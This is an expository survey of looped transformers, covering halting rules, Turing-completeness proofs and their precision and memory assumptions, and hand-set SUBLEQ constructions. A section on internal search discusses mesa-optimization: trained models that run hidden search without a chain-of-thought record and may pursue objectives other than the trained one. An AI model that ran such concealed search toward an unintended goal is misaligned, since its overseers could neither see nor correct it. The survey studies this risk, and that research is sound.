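# The Expressive Power of Looped Transformers and Its Limits

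## Looped transformers, expressive power and internal search

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights, and feeds each pass's output into the next. Researchers also call them universal, recurrent-depth or depth-recurrent transformers. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, sends its input once through a fixed stack of layers. A looped transformer can run for longer without gaining parameters, and users can change the number of passes after training.

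Theorists study the expressive power of looped transformers, meaning which computations they could carry out with some setting of the weights. Experimenters train looped networks and examine the results. Both kinds of work bear on the AI safety question of whether a trained network could run its own search inside its layers, with a length nobody fixed in advance. Such a search would leave no written record like a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a language model writes and reads back before it answers.

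### The layer and the loop

A transformer turns each token in a sequence, a word or fragment of a word, into a vector of d numbers. A layer then revises all the vectors in two steps. The first step, self-attention, computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector, compares each position's query with the keys of the other positions, and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of their values. If Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. In the second step, a small feedforward network processes each position separately. Both steps normally add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector also stores earlier results. This running store is called the residual stream.

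The number of layers limits how many sequential operations a transformer can perform in a single pass. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) illustrates this with the expression MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4). Every position can attend to every other from the first layer on, but the sum depends on the minimum, and the maximum depends on the sum. Deeper nesting requires more layers, but a standard transformer has the same number for every input.

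Weight tying, the use of one set of weights at every depth, loosens that limit. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, built a transformer on this principle. Write H(t) for the network's state after t iterations, a matrix with one row of d numbers for each of the m tokens, and x for the input. One iteration, a single pass through the shared block F, is then

H(t+1) = F(H(t), x).

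The x on the right stands for input injection, meaning that the block receives the original input again at every iteration. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026), the block takes the sum H(t) + H(0), where H(0) is the embedded input. Some designs leave injection out. The block of Dehghani and colleagues, for example, receives H(t) plus a code for each token's position and for the current iteration number.

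In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They explain the need for injection by analogy with gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step to fit some data. Each step has to use the data again, or the result would depend only on the initial guess. They also tried giving the block the current iteration number, but the resulting models could not extrapolate.

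Many designs add layers outside the loop that run only once. The model of Geiping and colleagues has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. With 32 iterations, these eight layers unfold to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use the same three-part form in their proofs.

Looping adds computation steps but does not enlarge the state. H(t) has m × d entries however large t becomes, and each iteration overwrites them. If every entry holds b bits, the state can take at most 2^(mdb) values. A deterministic block that receives no iteration number must therefore return to an earlier state within that many iterations, after which it repeats the same cycle of states.

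### Three halting rules

A looped model needs a halting rule, and the rules in the literature differ in how they set the number of iterations. One rule uses the same number for every input; Kuo and colleagues train some of their networks with 20 iterations. Another sets the number according to the input's length. Kuo and colleagues also train networks that add two n-digit binary numbers in n iterations, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions run the block log₂ n times, rounded up.

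The remaining rule is a test on the network's state. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's baseline version descends from a method called adaptive computation time. A small subnetwork turns each position's vector into a probability of halting, and the position stops changing once its accumulated probability passes a threshold. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also propose a variant that applies a single test to the whole sequence.

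A looped transformer can run for different numbers of iterations on two inputs of the same length only if it decides when to stop by testing its state. Theorists often describe depth as "dynamic" or "input-dependent", but in most theorems the number of iterations depends only on the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal repeat their middle layers "based on the input length", and Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, define the loop count as a function of length alone. Under such a rule, a maze with its exit beside the entrance gets as many iterations as a much harder maze on a grid of the same size.

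For many problems, setting the number of iterations by input length does not limit what a looped transformer can compute in principle. If a procedure needs at most T(n) steps on inputs of length n, and T is itself computable, the network can run for T(n) iterations and idle once it has the answer. Such a schedule fails when no such bound exists, as in a search that continues until it finds something. *LT2* (2026), a paper on more efficient looped language models, likewise attributes the power to simulate arbitrary Turing machines to input-dependent halting combined with unbounded depth, and says that a fixed number of iterations forfeits this power.

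That paper still uses a fixed iteration count in pre-training. Small changes to the penalty on extra iterations can make a model halt after one iteration on every token, or never halt before the cap. Models normally have such a cap. Dehghani and colleagues set a maximum number of steps, and Ray Chowdhury and Caragea note that one is still needed in practice. The iteration budget, the largest number of iterations allowed on an input, therefore stays finite even in networks that test their own state.

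### Machines, circuits and families of networks

Theorists measure expressive power against standard models of computation, such as the Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of rules. A class of devices is Turing complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some device in the class can compute it too. Dehghani and colleagues claim that their network is Turing complete only "under certain assumptions", which mostly concern memory.

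Precision is the number of bits used to store each internal value. Depending on the theorem, it may be constant, grow with the logarithm of the input length, or be unlimited. Svete and colleagues point out that telling N positions apart takes about log N bits, so the width of the vectors times their precision must grow at least that fast. Padding tokens are blank tokens appended to the input. Each one adds a row to H(t), which provides more working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses n³ padding tokens to decide whether a path joins two vertices of an n-vertex graph.

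Four complexity classes recur in the results:

- TC^0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, given gates that check whether more than some threshold of their inputs are on.
- NC contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when their depth may grow as a power of the logarithm of the input length; roughly, these are the problems that parallel computers solve fast.
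- P contains the problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length.
- PSPACE contains the problems that such a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Each class contains the one before it. Nobody has proved that NC is smaller than P, or that P is smaller than PSPACE, though most complexity theorists expect both. Many limits on transformers therefore come with a condition such as "unless NC = P".

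A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so these circuit classes are defined using families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length. Results about transformers often concern families too, since width or precision grows with the input length. Without further conditions, a family can decide languages that no algorithm can. Svete and colleagues give the example of a language that contains the string of N ones if the Nth Turing machine halts. A family of circuits can decide this language because each length needs only one stored bit. A family is uniform if a single feasible algorithm constructs all its members. Svete and colleagues mostly require this algorithm to run in logarithmic memory. The strictest condition, full uniformity, requires the same parameters for every length.

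Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about Turing completeness should not rest on a family of models, even a well-behaved one. A deployed model has one context window (the longest sequence it can process at once) and one precision. If the software around it summarises old text whenever the window fills up, the whole system can recognise only regular languages, which are those a machine with finitely many states can recognise. It therefore cannot check palindromes of arbitrary length. Cui and colleagues count looped constructions among the scaling families because longer inputs still need a longer window, even though extra iterations do not lengthen it. Their objection to the word "complete" is sound, but the theorems still hold as statements about how resources must grow, as Cui and colleagues accept.

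### Expressible, learnable and used

A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if a stated training method reaches such a setting from data. A trained network uses a procedure if it runs that procedure to produce its answers. Universality proofs show only that functions are expressible.

On graph connectivity, training may not find a solution that a looped transformer can express. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified looped attention block that has to mark every pair of vertices connected by a path. Each iteration triples the distance over which information has spread through the graph. For the weights that training can reach from the paper's starting conditions, a single number γ governs the block's behaviour. At γ = 1 the block only spreads information, and extra iterations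 do no harm. The block can express this setting, but training for a fixed number of iterations ends with γ below 1 whenever those iterations leave some error on the training graphs, because slightly damping the signal reduces the error at that depth.

The damping compounds when the block runs for more iterations. In one demonstration, a block trained with three iterations on four-vertex paths labels 16-vertex paths perfectly after six iterations, but fails after fewer or more.

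Training results sometimes match the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers to track a running product of permutations, and the depth they needed grew with the logarithm of the sequence length, roughly as the proofs predict. But good accuracy is not enough to identify which procedure a network uses. Kuo and colleagues found training runs that scored about equally on binary addition below 20 digits, but some stayed accurate on much longer numbers while the accuracy of others collapsed soon after 20 digits.

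### Internal search

Internal search is a computation inside the network that produces candidates, scores them against a criterion and acts on the best. It is open-ended if nothing fixes the number of candidates in advance. Iteration alone is not search, and the connectivity block, for example, iterates but never compares alternatives. A maze solver searches in this sense if it generates several routes and keeps the shortest, but not if it fills in dead ends until only the route remains.

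Much of the concern about such computations goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for whatever scores high on an objective that it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, so a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running any search, is not an optimizer.

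"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the "base optimizer" and uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself performs search. It warns that training might produce powerful search that the programmers never intended, and that the search might pursue a different objective from the one in training. For example, an agent might be trained with rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is later put in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may competently navigate to the red objects instead.

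Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues include the range of algorithms open to a model among their conditions for mesa-optimization. The paper calls this "model capacity" and defines it as the extent of the set of algorithms "capable of being found by the base optimizer". The forum version of the same text, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, calls it "algorithmic range", which is arguably the better label, since a large enough lookup table can store any finite set of answers but runs no algorithm except lookup. They say recurrent neural networks are more likely to produce mesa-optimizers, and a looped transformer is recurrent in depth. But their condition is about which algorithms training can find, and they add that training must also have an incentive to find them. A proof that a looped transformer can express an algorithm doesn't show that training can find it or has an incentive to.

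Hubinger and colleagues list other conditions that also bear on looping. They expect weight sharing and the ability to store intermediate results to favour compact general procedures, including search. They expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance instead. Learned halting rules often come with such a penalty. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, for example, add a term to the training loss that grows the later a position halts. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, the usual way of training a network to halt also discourages search.

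A toy model in the 2019 paper shows why varied tasks might favour search. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend on N kinds of task instance, each of which needs its own policy. A model that can apply x bits of search at run time costs f(x) bits to build, and what remains goes into tuning fixed responses, spread over all N. Each instance then benefits from a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x.

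Another bit of run-time search is worthwhile as long as the extra optimization it requires, f′(x), stays below N, so greater variety favors search. The computation available to the model at run time limits x, and more iterations raise that limit. The argument is explicitly conjecture, with no experiments to support it, and comes with a warning that without a precise definition of an optimizer it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one.

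### Four requirements for open-ended search

To get from looped transformers to open-ended internal search, an argument has to establish four things about the same network.

1. The number of serial steps grows with the problem. A fixed count rules this out, and a schedule allows it only as far as the input's length dictates. A network could instead score many candidates side by side, for example one at each padding token, but the amount of padding would then fix their number.

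2. Working memory grows with the problem. A search that tries candidates in turn can discard the failures, yet a mere counter over k candidates takes about log₂ k bits. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) observes that universal neural designs usually combine a repeated module with access to unbounded memory. The block also has to protect what it stores. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions erase old values so that they do not corrupt the next iteration, and Ray Chowdhury and Caragea argue for gates that hold some vectors unchanged while other parts of the computation catch up.

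3. The stop depends on the result. A search that ends when a candidate is good enough needs a test on the state, and a cap on iterations turns it into a bounded search, though perhaps one with a generous bound.

4. Training selects such a procedure. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty here reachability: gradient descent needs a path of nearly steady improvement to the algorithm, and a half-built search may not improve performance at all. Proofs can settle what an architecture allows in steps, memory and stopping. Whether training arrives at search is mostly a matter for experiment, and an experiment has to show that the network uses the search, since a good score may have come from something simpler.

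## Turing-completeness proofs and the precision and memory they assume

A network with fixed weights can hold a Turing machine's table of rules, since a small feedforward network can look up any finite set of rules. The endless tape is harder to represent because it needs memory that can grow. Fixed weights also fix the width of each row in a looped transformer's state, so its memory can grow only if the state gains rows or each number gains digits. The universality proofs differ mainly in which of these they assume.

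The definition of Turing completeness that Cui and colleagues use also covers partial functions, which are undefined on inputs where the machine would run forever. A looped transformer that always stops after a predetermined number of loops returns an output for every input, so it cannot compute a function that is undefined on some inputs.

### From the Universal Transformer to the Neural GPU

Dehghani and colleagues argue for universality in a single paragraph, starting from the Neural GPU, a network that Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2016. A Neural GPU keeps a grid of cells, each holding a vector, and updates them all at once by convolution, so each cell's new vector depends on those of nearby cells through a rule shared across the grid. It thus resembles a cellular automaton, and some cellular automata can simulate any Turing machine.

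Dehghani and colleagues turn a Universal Transformer into what they call "exactly a Neural GPU". They ignore the decoder, which writes the output, and keep the looped encoder. They set the weights so that self-attention, together with its residual connection, returns its input unchanged. For the second half of the block, which they call the transition function, they use a convolution over neighbouring positions. They set the number of iterations equal to the input length.

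The convolution carries all the information from one position to another, so this construction does not use attention. The reduction does not cover the version of the Universal Transformer whose transition function treats each position separately. Dehghani and colleagues also do not explain how to reproduce the Neural GPU's gates, which control how much of each cell to keep, or how to cancel the Universal Transformer's rescaling of every vector at each iteration.

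An appendix to the same paper gives a separate argument, based on depth, that a standard transformer cannot be universal at finite precision. Some functions require processing every input element in sequence, and a standard transformer with T layers cannot compute them on inputs longer than T. A Universal Transformer avoids this limit if its number of iterations grows with the input length, with or without a learned halting rule, but this does not prove that it is universal.

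The reduction, which supposedly shows that the Universal Transformer can imitate the Neural GPU, implies little about training. In Dehghani and colleagues' own experiments, with training on strings of 40 digits and testing on strings of 400, the Universal Transformer got 2% of the additions entirely right. The Neural GPU had a reported score of 100%, though with a special training curriculum.

### Why n iterations on n cells fall short

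Dehghani and colleagues claim universality "given sufficient memory", but the reduction as described does not provide enough memory. On an input of length n, a Neural GPU has a number of cells proportional to n and, in this construction, runs for n iterations, which is too little memory and too few steps for universality.

The first limit is time, because n iterations over n cells make n² cell updates. If each cell holds a fixed number of bits, a one-tape Turing machine can reproduce the run in about n² steps by sweeping along the row once per iteration. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some solvable problems take longer than this. With full attention restored, each iteration takes about n² comparisons and the run takes about n³, but some solvable problems take longer than that too.

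More iterations would not help a computation that runs out of cells, but padding the input with blank symbols can supply both cells and iterations. A Turing machine that halts after t steps visits at most t + 1 cells, so an input padded to length t + 1 is long enough to serve as the tape, and setting the number of iterations equal to that length allows enough of them. If "sufficient memory" means enough padding, it does give a simulation of any computation that halts.

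In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) object to the older argument that Neural GPUs are Turing complete because they resemble cellular automata. They call padding "only a partial solution" because somebody has to choose the amount, and nobody can decide in advance how much memory an arbitrary computation will need. One could double the padding and start again whenever the network fails to finish, but then the program doing the doubling would supply the open-ended part of the computation, and the network would only perform bounded runs.

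### A Turing machine simulated one output at a time

Pérez and colleagues avoid padding by allowing unlimited precision. They use the original encoder-decoder transformer, which does not loop over its layers. The encoder processes the input once, and the decoder then produces output vectors one at a time, reading all its earlier outputs as it does so. Each output corresponds to one step of the Turing machine and records the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its last move.

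To produce the next output, the decoder needs the next state, the next move and the symbol that the head will find after moving. The state and the move follow from the rule table. The symbol is harder to obtain, because the network never stores the tape itself. It has only a log of the machine's past steps, from which it must reconstruct the contents of one cell. Pérez and colleagues use three decoder layers:

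1. A feedforward network applies the rule table to the state and symbol at each step. This gives the next state, the symbol that the machine writes and the direction in which it moves, coded as −1 or +1.
2. Self-attention locates the head. By attending equally to all the steps so far, it returns the average of their moves. After i moves this average is c/i, where c is the head's position relative to its starting cell.
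3. Self-attention finds the most recent step at which the head stood on the same cell, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never visited the cell, the symbol is a blank.

Suppose the head moves right, right, left and right. The four moves average 2/4, so the head is now on cell 2. It was last there just before it moved left, so the cell contains whatever the machine wrote then. While the machine is still reading its input, the decoder takes the symbols from the encoder instead.

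The construction depends on hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or splits it evenly among tied positions. Softmax gives every position some weight, so it would mix other symbols into the one the decoder is retrieving. Pérez and colleagues score a query against a key by the negative absolute value of their dot product, so the key whose dot product with the query is closest to zero scores highest. For example, when the decoder retrieves the jth input symbol, position i scores −|i − j|, which is highest at i = j.

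For a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, the network needs only one encoder layer, the three decoder layers and vectors of 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 numbers, or 43 numbers for ten states and three symbols. Pérez and colleagues also require that a Turing machine can compute the input embedding and the stopping test in linear time. Otherwise, either of them could do the whole computation.

The recurrence here runs over generated outputs, while the depth stays at three decoder layers. Each output vector holds only a state, a symbol and a direction, so there are finitely many possible vectors, and they could be tokens from a finite vocabulary. This process would now be called a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the proof as the fundamental work on the subject and notes that many later proofs reuse its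 techniques. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal adapted it in 2024 to transformers without a separate encoder. The simulation adds a row of memory at every step, so it does not show what a loop over depth can do with a fixed number of rows.

### Why the proof fails at fixed precision

The proof also needs more bits per number as the computation continues, so no fixed number of bits is enough for every computation. The code for position i contains i, 1/i and 1/i², and the second decoder layer adds the fraction c/i. The number of bits grows slowly, since a whole number up to t takes about log₂ t bits. After a million steps, i needs about 20 bits and i² about 40.

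Pérez and colleagues argue that their network stops being Turing complete when precision is fixed. They first consider a transformer without positional codes. Its output depends only on the proportions in which symbols occur, because attention takes weighted averages. It gives the same output for aabb as for aaabbb, so it cannot recognise the strings with an even number of a's, although it can recognise those with more a's than b's by averaging +1 for each a and −1 for each b. Fixed precision allows only finitely many positional codes, so a symbol combined with its code is a symbol from a larger finite alphabet. Pérez and colleagues conclude that the same limitation returns.

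A concrete example supports their brief argument. Suppose there are K possible position codes and the input is longer than K. Then two positions, i and j with i < j, must share a code. Take the string with a's through position i and b's after it, and swap the symbols at i and j. The encoder receives the same vectors in a different order, which it cannot detect, so the network returns the same answer. But the swapped string has a b before an a. The network therefore cannot check whether all the a's precede all the b's, which a machine with only a few states can do.

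This argument applies to an encoder that processes the whole input at once and uses absolute positional encodings, but not to transformers that process tokens from left to right and use relative positional encodings.

### A tape inside one number

Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the early 1990s that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision. Pérez and colleagues summarise the method, which represents the tape as two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for the rest. When the head moves, one stack loses its top symbol and the other gains one.

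Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack as a single number between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The string 100110 becomes 0.311331 in base 4, which is 3453/4096 or about 0.843. If x is the stored number, and σ is the function that raises negative values to 0 and cuts values above 1 down to 1, simple arithmetic performs the stack operations:

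- reading the top symbol: σ(4x − 2)
- pushing a symbol b: x/4 + (2b + 1)/4
- removing the top symbol: 4x − (2·top + 1)

Because the digits 0 and 2 are unused, a stack with 0 on top has a value below 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. The first formula therefore returns exactly 0 or 1. With this method, a network with 10m + 30 neurons can simulate a machine with m states, using two network steps for each machine step.

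Pérez and colleagues use this result to prove that Neural GPUs are Turing complete with no more cells than the input needs. In their construction, the state of a simulated recurrent network passes along the row, one cell per iteration. After n iterations it reaches the last cell, which continues the simulation for as long as the computation lasts. If someone filled in the missing details of Dehghani and colleagues' reduction, the two results together would show that a loop over depth is universal without extra rows. The loop would have to run past n iterations, and its numbers would need unlimited precision.

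Small changes can destroy this kind of completeness. The proof for Neural GPUs assumes that the grid is padded with zeros beyond its edges. Pérez and colleagues prove that if the grid wraps around instead, the network is no longer Turing complete, because it cannot distinguish periodic inputs of different lengths.

Real hardware can store only a very short tape this way. The base-4 code takes two bits per symbol. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant bits, so one number can hold about 12 symbols. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is widely used for training language models, keeps 8 significant bits, enough for about 4 symbols. With two stacks, the tape has about 24 cells in float32 and 8 in bfloat16. If the network pushes another symbol onto a full stack, the hardware rounds the result and corrupts the symbols at the bottom. A code with one bit per symbol would at best double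 these figures. Adding neurons lengthens the tape proportionally, but a given network has a fixed number of them.

Assuming too much precision, by contrast, makes a network too powerful. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that a real number can hold infinitely many digits, and that networks with real-valued weights are strictly more powerful than Turing machines. For example, a single weight could contain the answer to every instance of the halting problem. Pérez and colleagues avoid this by allowing only rational numbers, each of which has a finite description.

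### Counting the states of a loop

With n rows, d numbers per row and p bits per number, a loop over depth has at most 2^(ndp) states. If the loop is autonomous, meaning deterministic and given no iteration number, it must repeat a state within that many iterations and cycle from then on. If a halting test that depends only on the state hasn't stopped the loop by then, it never will.

Halting is therefore decidable for these networks by running the loop for 2^(ndp) iterations and checking whether it has stopped. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide halting for all Turing machines, so autonomous loops with fixed d and p, and with rows only for the input, are not Turing complete under any halting rule.

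The same reasoning shows that the problems they can solve are limited. An ordinary computer can simulate the loop by storing the current state, the next state and a counter, which takes about 3ndp bits plus a little working space. With d and p constant, this memory is linear in n. Some solvable problems need more, for instance memory proportional to n², and the loop cannot solve these however many iterations it runs.

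In practice the limit on memory matters far more than the limit on time. A loop with 100 tokens and 64 sixteen-bit numbers per token has a state of 102,400 bits, or 12.8 kilobytes. The number of possible states has more than 30,000 decimal digits, so the loop could run without repeating a state for far longer than anyone would wait. Linear memory is also enough for some very long searches. A program can check whether a logical formula with n variables can be true by trying all 2^n assignments in turn, and it needs only n bits to record the current one. An autonomous loop might therefore search through exponentially many candidates, but it could not search for a proof of arbitrary length, because a long enough candidate would not fit in the state.

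Allowing more precision or more tokens raises the memory limit but does not remove it. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, as p = c log₂ n, the state has cdn log₂ n bits, which is only slightly more than linear in n. If the input also receives a polynomial number of padding tokens, the memory becomes polynomial. The network can then solve only problems in PSPACE, however many iterations it performs, provided that its weights are the same for every length or that a program can construct them in polynomial memory. Halting remains decidable in both cases. Stricter limits on the number of iterations give smaller classes, which a later section covers. The argument no longer applies if p is unbounded.

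Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove a corresponding memory bound for transformers that generate tokens. If a transformer has constant size and precision, and each new token depends only on the last s(n) tokens, where s(n) is at least the input length n, then a Turing machine can simulate it using memory proportional to s(n), no matter how many tokens the transformer generates. The machine keeps the last s(n) tokens in a buffer, and each time it computes a new token, it adds that token and deletes the oldest.

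The counting argument does not cover networks that receive the iteration number. Dehghani and colleagues add a code for this number, made of sines and cosines, before each iteration, so the same state may lead to different next states at iterations 5 and 500. Rounded to p bits, the code takes finitely many values, but they need not repeat in a fixed cycle, because no whole number of iterations is an exact multiple of 2π.

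If the code repeats after P iterations, for example because the program counts them with a fixed-size integer that returns to zero, then the state and the code together take at most P × 2^(ndp) values, and the bound gains a factor of P. If the code never repeats, a computer simulating the network must also keep track of t, which takes about log₂ t bits and so grows without limit. The network can read this counter but cannot write to it, so the counter is a poor substitute for a tape. Dehghani and colleagues' learned halting rule also has a maximum number of steps, so every run ends whether or not the code repeats.

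### A loop that gains a row at each iteration

A loop over depth can avoid the counting bound if its state grows. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, the network appends one blank token after every iteration, so an input of n symbols and two boundary markers has n + 2 + t rows after t iterations. The paper proves that this network can simulate any Turing machine, although its weights have constant precision.

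The rows serve as the tape. One neuron marks the position of the tape head, and other neurons in that row hold the machine's state. Two attention heads retrieve information from the rows on either side. The feedforward network then applies the rule table and moves the mark. The tape head moves at most one cell per iteration and the tape grows at the same rate, so the head cannot run off the end. A neuron at the first position determines when the computation stops. If the computation never stops, the output is undefined, as the definition with partial functions requires.

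The paper limits only the weights to constant precision and assumes rational arithmetic for the activations, the values that the network computes as it runs. The tape simulation probably doesn't depend on rational arithmetic, since it seems to need little more than a few yes-or-no values in each row. The growing context matters much more. Most looped transformers, including the one that Geiping and colleagues trained on text, keep the number of rows fixed while they iterate. So do some loops with hand-set weights, such as one that emulates SUBLEQ, a computer with a single instruction. The counting bound applies to all of these if they are deterministic and receive no iteration number.

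### Generated tokens as the tape

A transformer that writes tokens and reads them back gains memory with each token, without any change to its design. Li and Wang show that such a network can be Turing complete with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision. They simulate a Post machine, which has a queue where a Turing machine has a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. It can compute everything a Turing machine can, because the queue can hold the contents of a tape and rotate until the required symbol reaches the front.

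A context window of fixed length works like a queue, since each new token pushes the oldest one out. In Li and Wang's construction, every token stands for a symbol and a machine state. The network has one layer with a single attention head, which fetches the symbol from the oldest token. The newest token supplies the state, and a feedforward network applies the rule table to produce the next token. The positional code is 2 for the oldest token, 1 for the newest and 0 for all those between. All values in the network are small whole numbers, so constant precision is enough for the activations as well as the weights.

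This saves memory but takes more time. Pérez and colleagues' network needs the complete log of past steps, so its memory grows with the running time, while Li and Wang's window has to grow only with the amount of tape in use. However, simulating a machine that takes t steps on s cells may require about t × s tokens, since a single move to the left can mean rotating the whole queue. Together with the memory bound above, the construction shows that constant-size transformers with a window of order s(n) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory of order s(n). With a polynomial window, they can therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. These include the puzzle game Sokoban, whose positions are easy to store, although most researchers expect solving it to take more than polynomial time.

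The network's positional code still depends on the window length, because it has to mark the token at the far end of the window. Li and Wang give an explicit formula for this code and keep every other parameter fixed. For any given window length, the network has finitely many possible contexts, so it must eventually halt or repeat itself, just like a loop with a fixed number of rows. Cui and colleagues would therefore classify the result as a statement about a family of models.

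Li and Wang also mention that their transformer could run Levin's universal search, an algorithm that solves any search problem as fast, asymptotically, as the best algorithm for that problem. Constant precision therefore does not prevent a transformer from expressing a very general search. But this search would take place in the generated tokens, so keeping them would preserve a record of every step, written in machine states and symbols rather than readable sentences.

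*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt. The paper notes that real models differ from those in such proofs because they use softmax attention and have a bounded context window. It also notes that the existence of a suitable transformer does not imply that a transformer would learn to simulate these computations.

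Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) address the first gap in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. Softmax is bad at picking out a single tape cell but good at counting, because equal attention to all tokens gives the share of each kind. They therefore simulate counter machines, which store a few whole numbers that they can change by fixed amounts and compare with zero. With enough counters, such a machine is as powerful as a Turing machine. Each generated token names the rule the machine has just applied, and the network finds a counter's current value by adding the changes implied by the tokens so far to the counter's starting value.

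One of their examples tests whether a string contains an even number of a's. The machine subtracts two from the count of a's at each step and accepts if the count reaches zero. With four a's, the network writes two subtraction tokens, computes 4 − 2·2 = 0 and accepts. With five, it writes three and reaches −1, where no rule applies, so it rejects.

Counting ignores the order of the symbols, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this version cannot recognise palindromes. They restore full Turing completeness with a relative positional encoding that is the same for every simulated machine. The network first adds dummy tokens until the length of the sequence, written in binary, encodes the positions of one letter in the input, and then does the same for each of the other letters. An input of m symbols requires a sequence of at least 2^(m+1) tokens, so an input of 20 symbols needs more than two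 million tokens before the simulation begins. Each parameter has a fixed number of bits, but precision is not entirely constant because the network multiplies its attention scores by log n to keep attention sharp on long sequences.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the theory by training transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers. Training inputs had up to 100 symbols and test inputs up to 300. When the inputs represented each number as a run of identical letters, accuracy stayed above 99.6% without positional encoding. When the numbers were in binary, accuracy was 100% with the relative encoding, but without it, accuracy fell to 0.4% or less on inputs longer than 100 symbols. The theory correctly predicted which networks would need the encoding. However, the test inputs were at most three times as long as the training inputs, so the results are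 little evidence about computations of unlimited length. Jiang and colleagues also prove that learning can succeed at every length, but their proof covers an idealised procedure that favours the simplest transformer consistent with the data, not gradient descent.

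## Programs run by looped transformers with hand-set weights

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a looped transformer by hand so that it works like a small processor and executes one instruction at each iteration. The program is part of the input, so the same weights can run any program that fits in the input. This machine is more practical than a Turing machine. Turing machines are awkward to program, so a proof that a transformer can simulate one gives little idea of how it would run a particular algorithm.

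The processor has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c; otherwise it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, a computer that has only this instruction is Turing complete.

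### Addresses and copying

The input has n positions, each with its own vector, divided into three areas. The scratchpad holds the data currently in use, including the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. Each memory position stores one N-bit integer. The remaining positions hold the instructions, each consisting of three addresses, a, b and c.

An address is a position's index in binary, with −1 in place of 0. With 16 positions, an address has four entries, and position 5 (0101 in binary) has the address (−1, 1, −1, 1). The dot product of this address with itself is 4. With any other address it is at most 2, because each differing bit lowers it by 2. Attention can therefore look up a position by using the address in the scratchpad as the query and the positions' own addresses as the keys, since the matching position gets the highest score.

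Softmax gives that position nearly all the weight if the network first multiplies the scores by a large factor λ. At λ = 10, a position whose address is wrong in one bit gets e^(−20) times the weight of the right one, or about two billionths. The weights on the wrong positions add up, so λ has to grow with the length of the input, though only slowly. For a copying error of at most ε, Giannou and colleagues require λ ≥ ln(n³/ε), which is about 25 for n = 1,024 positions and ε = 0.01.

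Each copy also needs a correction because queries and keys come from the same matrix. The pointer in the scratchpad therefore matches itself as well as its target, and the attention head returns the average of the old scratchpad content x and the target's content y. The feedforward network doubles this average and subtracts x, which leaves y. Writing to memory uses the same attention pattern, but the feedforward network updates the target position instead of the scratchpad. A marker bit that is on only in the scratchpad switches the update on or off at each position.

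### One instruction in nine layers

A single iteration takes the network through a full processor cycle:

1. Fetch: one layer copies the instruction at the program counter's address into the scratchpad.
2. Copy the operands: two attention heads in one layer copy the numbers in cells a and b.
3. Subtract: three feedforward networks flip the bits of the first number, add one to get its negative, and add that to the second number.
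4. Write back: one layer copies the result into cell b.
5. Test: one layer sets a flag to 1 if the result is zero or negative. A negative number has its leading bit on, and zero has every bit off.
6. Branch: two layers work out the address of the following instruction and choose between it and c.
7. Clean up: one layer removes the small errors left by softmax.

The total is nine layers with two heads if the layer that copies the operands also contains the first subtraction network. Each position's vector has 8 log₂ n + 3N + 1 entries, or 105 for 1,024 positions and 8-bit integers.

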